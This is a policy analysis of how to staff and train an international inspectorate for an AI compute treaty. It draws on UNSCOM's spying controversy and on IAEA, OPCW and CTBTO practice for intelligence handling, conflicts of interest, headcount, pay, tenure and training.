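The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent and paid nearly all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. Its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, came from the US State Department, as he recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). Iraq had evidence, or at least a suspicion that later reports supported, that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for a few governments. It complained about this and for a time banned American inspectors.

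UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, with Iraq's consent. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who installed the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept the Iraqi army's communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told Duelfer about the operation but didn't tell Rolf Ekeus or Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM in those years.

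Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny his account. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found anything unusual. According to CBS News, former inspector Scott Ritter made broader claims about CIA officers on inspection teams but did not offer proof for every claim.

The American government did confirm a separate operation, which UNSCOM had requested, to intercept the radio messages of Iraqi security services that were helping to hide weapons. Those services also guarded Saddam Hussein, and Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites reports that the information helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. If so, even authorised cooperation gave Iraq a serious reason to distrust inspectors.

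The spying reports made UNSCOM much harder to defend, but they did not end the inspections. Iraq had stopped those in August 1998 and the routine monitoring in October, months before the newspapers published the details. It also had its own reasons to keep inspectors out, since it had hidden weapons programmes from the beginning. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff, as UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* notes.

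An inspectorate can lose experience when it replaces its staff with new people. According to the Washington Institute, some members of the Security Council wanted UNMOVIC to leave out experienced inspectors to placate Iraq. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, refused to start with an entirely new staff, though at least two-thirds of the people at its predecessor, UNSCOM, had already left.

AI institutes would recreate part of UNSCOM's arrangement if they lent evaluators to an inspectorate and kept paying them. Such loans are safest for writing procedures or testing equipment at headquarters. It would be safer for the inspectorate itself to employ any evaluators who visit foreign data centres. Equipment is also a risk, as the relay stations showed. If one government supplied all the power meters and network recorders, other states would need to take some apart and choose at random which ones to use.

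### Receiving intelligence without giving everyone a clearance

An inspectorate still needs intelligence, because people who know about a hidden data centre are more likely to tell a government than a treaty body. In June 2000, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that he wanted a "one-way street", in which governments would give UNMOVIC intelligence and get none in return. A single specialist would receive the material and judge how reliable it was. Blix would be able to see all of it, and the government that supplied it would decide whether anyone else could.

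Under an AI treaty, a government might report that an aluminium smelter contained a secret data centre. The specialist would compare the report with satellite images and power records, then ask the reporting government for permission to use the address. The inspectors would receive the address and a list of things to check, but not the name of the engineer who had provided the information. Only the specialist and the head of the inspectorate would need permission to see the original report, and the reporting government could remove the most sensitive details even from their copy.

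Blix had used this method when he led the IAEA and thought it had worked. He admitted that information could not flow only from governments to the inspectorate, because an inspectorate has to tell governments what it is interested in. An AI inspectorate that asked about one smelter would reveal that it suspected that smelter, but it could hide its suspicion by asking about twenty at once.

The treaty's reporting rules would also have to preserve the supplier's control over the material. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, a British report about a Chinese data centre would go to China unfiltered, so Britain would probably not send it. The IAEA's confidentiality rule would suit such reports better, with an explicit promise that not even the Board would learn the source's identity.

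The specialist sees only what the supplying government chooses to send, which is a harder problem. In the operation that UNSCOM had requested, the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. That division may have been reasonable, but UNSCOM could not check it. Suppose a government intercepts three messages about a delivery of AI chips to a warehouse, and a fourth recording that the chips went back to the seller. If it passes on only the first three, the specialist will wrongly conclude that the warehouse still has the chips, even though every message is genuine.

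Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation in circulation as valid information. An inspectorate could record how often each government's reports proved correct, but collecting enough cases would take years. Two governments with matching reports may also be unwilling to reveal whether they share a source.

It is therefore safer to use intelligence to decide where to look and to base findings on what inspectors can show. If they visit the smelter and count 5,000 chips, the finding no longer depends on the original report. If the state refuses entry, the inspectorate can report the refusal. It should not report a secret data centre based on a message that the accused government can't read and that the inspectorate's own staff have seen only in part.

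### A former employee of a rival company

Conflicts of interest would be common in an AI inspectorate, because much of the relevant experience comes from a few competing companies. In a hypothetical case, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute previously spent five years training models at an American AI company and still owns shares in it. An inspectorate proposes to send her to a Chinese competitor of her former employer, to judge whether a declared training run could have taken as long as the competitor claims. She is well qualified, but China objects.

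China could have commercial objections to an inspector who used to work at an AI company and still holds shares in it. She might recognise a valuable training method and take it back to the company. Her shares might also gain value if she reported a violation and the inspectorate shut down a rival's chips. China could also object to her present job at an AI evaluation institute. The institute works with national security experts and gets early access to American companies' models, so China could suspect her of gathering information for both. The suspicion will be stronger if she has a British clearance.

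China might also object to an inspector because she is good at detecting false declarations. Since China doesn't have to give a reason, the inspectorate couldn't easily tell this motive from the others. The best response is to address the legitimate concerns and see whether China still objects.

| Remedy | What it would do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the shares | Remove her direct financial interest | Friends and future jobs at the company |
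| Recusal, or withdrawing from a case | Keep her away from her former employer and its rivals | Few frontier companies may be left for her to inspect |
| Cooling-off period before inspecting | Make her knowledge of her old employer less current | Her expertise ages too |
| Cooling-off period before returning to industry | Make the Chinese company's secrets less valuable | She may refuse the job or want compensation |
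| Mixed team | Let colleagues of other nationalities check her judgement | More people see the secrets |
| Managed access | Limit what she sees | She may miss evidence |

A two-year cooling-off period would cover one to four cycles of AI capabilities, at Leklem and Maheshwari's estimate of 6 to 24 months per cycle. That might be enough to make most training secrets stale, but an inspector who had spent four cycles away from training would be less able to judge a new run. A two-year ban on returning to a company makes more sense than a two-year wait before inspecting, because it protects the host and lets the inspector work while their knowledge is current.

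Managed access would also need adapting. The American arrangement with the IAEA allows the host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of a site. Inspectors can often work at a nuclear plant with the office computers switched off, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. The Chinese company could keep its training code on a machine in a secured room and let the inspectors run agreed calculations on it. A company technician would type the commands, much as the IAEA requires plant operators to run their own equipment.

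For a first inspection, the inspectorate could keep the researcher at headquarters. She would sell her shares, leave the institute for a contract with the inspectorate and accept a cooling-off period before any return to industry. She would use only the company's declaration to calculate how long the training run should have taken, and write down which results would be suspicious. An electrical engineer and an evaluator from two other countries would then visit the site with her calculations. They could send her the total running time and power use, but not the code.

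This would answer most of the reasonable objections, but the inspectorate would not have her judgement on the spot, and she might have noticed something in the logs that her colleagues missed. If the figures didn't match, the inspectorate could ask China to let her into the secured room for a day, accompanied by the evaluator. If China refused her and then several other people with the same expertise, the inspectorate would have grounds to take the refusals to its governing body.

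## Staffing an AI inspectorate: numbers, training, pay and tenure

An inspectorate needs enough staff to replace any inspector a state refuses with someone who has the same skills. No AI treaty exists to set that number, so any staffing plan is an illustration. All five inputs to the plan below are assumptions.

### How many inspectors

The calculation multiplies out a year's work and divides it by the time each person can spend on it:

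inspectors = sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

| Input | Assumption | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 100 | With 20,000 chips each, they would hold about a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips |
| Visits to each site | 6 a year | One every two months |
| Team | 6 people | Three pairs |
| Length of a visit | 5 days | Leaves out travel |
| Field days per inspector | 100 a year | About twice the IAEA's average |

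These inputs give 600 visits and 18,000 inspector-days a year, which would take 180 inspectors.

Five days is about right if the team has to check 300 chips in 300 different servers. If a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes per chip, each of the three pairs will spend 25 hours on the chips, or just over three working days. That leaves less than two days for the building, the sensors and the logs.

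The figure of 100 field days is harder to defend, because it means 20 working weeks away from home, while IAEA inspectors average about 51 days. An inspectorate that left most of the evaluation work to separate analysts could get closer to 100, but it would probably lose staff faster. The next table shows the effect of this and other changes.

| Change to the plan | Calculation | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
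| None | 18,000 ÷ 100 | 180 |
| Two travel days per visit count as field days | 25,200 ÷ 100 | 252 |
| 51 field days each | 18,000 ÷ 51 | 353 |
| Twelve visits a year to the 20 largest sites, three to the rest | 14,400 ÷ 100 | 144 |
| Two people always present at the ten largest sites, six visits to the rest | 103 + 162 | 265 |
| Two people always present at all 100 sites | 2 × 100 × 8,760 ÷ 1,700 | About 1,030 |

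The last two rows assume that each person works 1,700 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping two people at one site around the clock takes about ten employees. Votkinsk had thirty Americans, three times as many, so even 1,030 could be too low.

Staffing estimates based on existing inspectorates vary widely. IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field in 2023 and made about 3,000 inspections in 2024. If those years were similar, an average inspection took about five inspector-days, compared with 30 in this plan. At five days each, 30 people could make all 600 visits. OPCW (2024) gives a target of 200 chemical industry inspections for that year, or about two for each of its roughly 100 inspectors. At that rate, 600 visits would take 300 people, though this is probably too high because OPCW inspectors also have other work. If 180 is quoted as a forecast, 30 and 350 should be quoted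 too.

Cameras and meters could replace most of the people in the last row. Leklem and Maheshwari found in the Uppsala data that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But the meters would need to work, and the inspectorate would need technicians to maintain them.

The inspectorate would also need some spare capacity for challenge inspections. Twenty inspections a year, each taking ten people ten days, would add 2,000 inspector-days, or 20 inspectors. Most of that time might go unused. The OPCW's member states asked its secretariat to stay ready for challenge inspections, and the director-general was still reporting on that readiness 22 years later, in *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

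Inspectors make up about a third of the IAEA's safeguards staff. At the same proportion, an AI inspectorate with 180 inspectors would have a total staff of about 570. The other 390 would include the tracers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and equipment technicians.

A plausible team of six has a leader, two data-centre engineers, an electronics specialist, a digital forensic examiner and one evaluation researcher. The inspectorate's 180 inspectors would then include 30 evaluation researchers. The institutes in the international network could probably supply those 30 between them, but not the other 150 inspectors.

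### Replacing the people who leave

If inspectors stay for seven years, 180 posts need about 26 new people a year. Finding them would take about 470 applications if the share of well-qualified applicants were the same as at the IAEA between 2005 and 2008. If inspectors stay for only three years, the inspectorate needs 60 new people and about 1,090 applications a year. Both application figures assume that every well-qualified applicant accepts the job.

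Short stays also leave the inspectorate with less experience. If new staff take one to two years to become fully capable, as GAO found at the IAEA, an inspector who stays seven years works at full skill for five or six of them, and one who stays three years for only one or two. With three-year stays, between a third and two-thirds of the inspectors would still be learning at any time.

### What inspectors and AI engineers earn

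Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior machine-learning engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for either range, but readers can check the first against official documents.

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) sets pay for the United Nations system. Under ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, which took effect in January 2026, net pay at grade P-3 starts at $71,335 and rises over 13 steps to $92,127. Staff also receive a post adjustment based on the local cost of living. An IAEA notice for a P-3 inspector lists an adjustment of $35,382, and IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* lists $53,749 on top of a higher base. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a notice that closed in February 2026, estimates the total at $8,727 a month.

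| Post | Annual pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspector, P-3 | About $104,700 | Based on the monthly estimate, which varies with family status |
| IAEA inspector, P-3, first step | About $106,700 | Tax-free |
| IAEA senior inspector, P-5, first step | About $156,900 | Tax-free |
| UK AI Security Institute, research posts | £65,000 to £145,000 | Taxed |
| Senior engineer in frontier AI | $500,000 to $3 million | Presumably taxed |

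The Uppsala pay range is about right for ordinary inspectors but too low for senior ones. IAEA staff also get six weeks' leave, a rental subsidy and a grant for their children's education.

Inspectorates can compete with the AI institutes on pay. A researcher at the top of the AI Security Institute's scale earns £145,000. After British income tax and national insurance, that leaves roughly £89,000, or about $115,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, which is only slightly more than a new IAEA inspector receives. Most institute staff earn less, so many could move to Vienna or The Hague without a pay cut.

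AI companies are much harder to compete with. The bottom of their range is nearly five times an IAEA inspector's starting pay, though tax would narrow the gap. The AI Security Institute lists former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among its staff, so some people do accept such a cut. The institute pays a technical allowance on top of the civil service salary, and at the highest level this makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 total.

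An inspectorate could copy the allowance. Raising 30 evaluators' pay from about $107,000 to $500,000 each would cost about $12 million a year, less than a tenth of the CTBTO's 2025 budget. Member states could afford that, but the evaluators would earn almost five times as much as the engineers working beside them. The engineers might reasonably object, since visits depend on their work too. A smaller allowance, enough to attract people who already want to leave industry, seems more realistic.

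### Auditors would want the same people

National regulators may also compete for the same staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how domestic rules could develop. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments, which outside auditors might carry out. Auditors would then check usage reports from the largest data centres, and regulators might eventually inspect the sites.

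New audit laws of this kind would create jobs for people who can assess a training run or check a usage report against the computers in a data centre. Auditors could take those jobs without moving abroad or waiting for a foreign state to accept them. If AI companies also let outside evaluators work in their offices, both would recruit from the same small group. An inspectorate that opened in the same year would probably find hiring harder.

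After a few years the competition could become an advantage. An auditor who had checked twenty company data centres would already know much of what a new inspector has to learn, and an embedded evaluator might have followed a training run from start to finish, which few institute staff have done. Such recruits would be more like the reactor engineers the IAEA hired, though the inspectorate would still have to teach them about treaties and hostile governments and deal with their ties to the companies.

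### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW normally lets its professional staff, except language staff, stay for seven years at most. The limit doesn't apply to support staff. Tatsuya Abe (2007), in a study for the Japanese foreign ministry's research journal, traces the negotiations behind the rule. States wanted to prevent staff from abusing contract extensions, stop the secretariat from becoming a bureaucracy and keep new talent available. The director-general asked for nine years, warning that a shorter limit would make the organisation less effective, raise the cost of recruitment and training, and destabilise it if many people left together.

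States adopted the seven-year limit in July 1999 but took almost four more years to agree on when the seven years had begun. Some wanted to count from the OPCW's foundation in 1997, which would have brought many departures forward, but the states settled on July 1999. OPCW (2003) then set the average turnover at one-seventh of the staff each year. According to Abe, that meant replacing 40 to 50 people a year, and the personnel department's workload doubled in the first year.

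The same decision let the director-general keep some people longer until January 2009. OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) moved that date to April 2012, as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". States used the same words when they changed the arrangement again in OPCW (2011). By March 2025 they had approved three more exceptions.

| Exception | Who qualifies | Extra time | Maximum |
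|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring inspectors, since 2014 | Former inspectors, if nobody else suitable is available | Up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| Extensions, November 2023 | Excellent staff whose work needs continuity | Three extensions of one year | 10 posts |
| General rehiring, March 2025 | Former staff, normally after a three-year break | Another seven years, once | 20 posts |

The first exception shows why the OPCW kept needing more exceptions. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) warned that 21 inspection team leaders would reach their tenure limit in 2023. The pandemic had reduced inspections for three years, so too few junior inspectors had the experience to replace them. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors left in 2023, including those 21 leaders. With even turnover, an inspectorate of about 100 would have lost 14.

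In 2023, states failed to agree on general rehiring of former employees because some feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). This was a serious concern, since every former employee who returns takes a post that could have gone to someone from a country with few staff. Sixteen months later, the OPCW allowed rehiring with a cap of 20 posts and a review in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

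An inspectorate that is allowed to rehire former staff may still find that none apply. The OPCW advertised its post of *Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire* a second time, with a deadline in August 2026, probably because the first advert had not attracted a suitable candidate.

The direct financial cost of a tenure limit may be small. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which has a similar rule, estimated in its *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) that it would have to replace its entire staff within ten years. It put the saving from letting professional staff stay longer at $4.2 million out of $186.5 million over that period, or about 2%. IRENA's management was arguing for longer stays, so it had no reason to understate the saving. The stronger objection is the loss of experience, which is much harder to price.

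The CTBTO also has a seven-year limit, made up of a three-year contract and two extensions of two years each. Its experience shows why such a limit needs careful drafting. In 2004 an international tribunal overturned the CTBTO's refusal to renew an employee's contract, partly because the contract did not include the limit. According to Abe, six OPCW employees lost a similar case the following year because the staff rules already contained the limit when the OPCW extended their contracts.

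An AI inspectorate would have a better reason than the OPCW to replace some of its staff often. An evaluator who stayed for seven years would spend at least three of Leklem and Maheshwari's capability cycles away from model development. A four-year limit, with the right to return after working elsewhere, might suit evaluators better. Team leaders and forensic examiners rely on skills that go out of date more slowly, so there is little reason to make them leave after seven years, when they are becoming most useful.

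A new inspectorate should also vary the length of its first inspectors' terms. If all 180 started in the same year with a seven-year limit, they would all leave in the same year. The inspectorate could divide them into seven groups of about 26, with maximum stays from three to nine years. One group would then leave each year, and the inspectorate would lose at most a seventh of its experience in a bad year for recruitment.

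### A six-month training course

The course could last 26 weeks, about as long as the IAEA's current programme for new inspectors. The length of each part is a guess that would need testing with the first class.

1. In the first six weeks, everyone would take common modules on the treaty, data centres, chips, sampling, evidence, confidentiality and negotiating with a host.
2. They would spend the next four weeks in a mock data hall, working in mixed teams.
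3. A specialist track would take ten weeks.
4. In the last six weeks, each trainee would join three supervised inspections.

The mock data hall could have 40 servers, four with working AI chips and the rest with broken or imitation parts. At the price in the Lui smuggling case, those four would cost about $1.1 million. Instructors would remove a few chips, swap serial numbers, hide a fast cable between two racks or delete a job from the logs. People who have run data centres would play the host and offer a mix of true and false innocent explanations.

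In some sessions, the instructors should plant no violations. A false alarm in a real inspection could cause a diplomatic incident, so instructors need to count false alarms as well as missed violations. They also need many sessions to estimate a team's detection rate precisely. If a team detects eight of ten planted violations, its observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

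The OPCW already gives its inspectors both common and specialist duties. It recruits them as analytical chemists, chemical production technologists, weapons and munitions specialists, or health and safety specialists. All four kinds prepare inspections, carry them out and help with reports. The chemist leads a sub-team when an industry inspection includes sampling, and the production technologist calculates whether the materials entering and leaving a plant balance. An AI evaluator could likewise lead the rerun of a declared job during a visit, while an engineer checks whether the chip-hours add up.

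Under the OPCW notice, munitions specialists can also qualify without a degree if they have certified training, for example from the police or the military, and at least 11 years' experience. An AI inspectorate that required a degree would probably turn away some of the best data-centre technicians and customs officers.

Recruits would arrive with different gaps.

| | Evaluation researcher | Data-centre engineer | Customs investigator |
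|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows | Statistics, model behaviour, long transcripts | Power, cooling, networks and ordinary repairs | False documents, shell companies, questioning people |
| Main gap | How the building works and how to handle an unwilling host | How to preserve evidence and test an operator's explanation | What a training run is and which equipment it needs |
| Specialist track | Rerunning jobs and estimating how long they should take | Reading sensors and finding hidden capacity | Matching serial numbers with shipments, leases and power contracts |
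| Exercise in the mock hall | Find a deleted job without touching the host's server | Find a disguised fast link | Find the chip with a false purchase history |
| First assignment | Headquarters, then visits with reruns | Routine visits | Supply-chain desk, then challenge inspections |

The engineer would probably be ready for routine visits first, because most of the on-site work involves equipment they already know. Their likely weakness is sympathy with site staff, since someone who has spent ten years apologising for late repairs may accept a missing chip too easily.

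The evaluation researcher has more to learn about the facility and would have to stop trying out commands without permission. The customs investigator needs enough machine learning to understand why 200 chips joined by fast links matter more than 200 spread across separate offices, but does not need to know how to train a model. Six months of training would not prepare any of them to do another's job, but a team of six does not need its members to be interchangeable.

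Supervised inspections would be easy to arrange once the inspectorate was running. If each of 26 trainees went on three inspections, with two trainees to a team, the class would need only 39 of the year's 600 inspections. But the first class would have no experienced AI inspectors to follow and no treaty sites to visit, so former IAEA and OPCW inspectors would have to supervise it at commercial data centres that had volunteered.

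### Four ways to build the inspectorate

Governments could start by expanding the AI institutes. Belfield suggests that an international AI agency could grow out of their network in five phases. The institutes would first evaluate new models and then share data and methods, and both of these phases are already under way. Next, governments would agree on common safeguards at international summits. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance, and trial audits of data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA's safeguards also began on a small scale, so a modest start need not prevent a strong inspectorate later.

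The main argument for this route is speed. The British institute already has offices, software and a pay scale that attracts researchers, and its technical team roughly tripled in about two years. But the institutes would not need the missing skills until the fifth phase, and might put off hiring for them until then. China would also have little reason to treat British government staff as neutral inspectors.

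A new international body could hire engineers, examiners and tracers from the start and make former institute staff one division of about 30. Leklem and Maheshwari favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and inspectors would follow up anomalies. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. This design fits the skills gap best because evaluators would do only the work they are good at.

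Staffing the inspectorate would also be slow. The OPCW notice closed on 22 February 2026 and gave an expected start date of 17 August, almost six months later. With a six-month course and two classes of 26 a year, a new body would take about three and a half years to train 180 inspectors, and longer to give them experience. States would have to pay for most of this before they saw any results.

With a roster like the CTBTO's, the inspectorate would need fewer permanent staff and would not have to match roster members' salaries all year. About 100 people, each giving 20 field days a year, could carry out 20 challenge inspections annually. Routine visits would take 900 people, which would make a roster unmanageable. An AI company might also be reluctant to release its best engineer during the week of a major training run.

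States could also inspect each other. If the United States and China each had 50 declared sites, each would need about 90 inspectors under the basic plan. Each could choose people it already trusted, give them access to national intelligence and start without creating an international organisation. States have long combined mutual inspection with national technical means, such as satellites and similar monitoring. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with this monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment from it, come from bilateral agreements.

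Mutual inspection becomes wasteful as more states join. If ten states each had ten data centres and wanted to inspect all of one another's, each state would need 162 inspectors, or 1,620 altogether. Each data centre would receive 54 visits a year, more than one a week. Smaller states couldn't afford such a team and would have to rely on an ally's word.

Mutual inspection therefore makes most sense for a first agreement between the United States and China, especially if they want to start within a year or two. A treaty with many members would need the new body for routine visits, and a roster could provide most of the people for challenge inspections. Expanding the institutes is the weakest way to get inspectors, but it is a good way to prepare for any of the other three options if the institutes start hiring data-centre engineers and forensic examiners before a treaty requires them.
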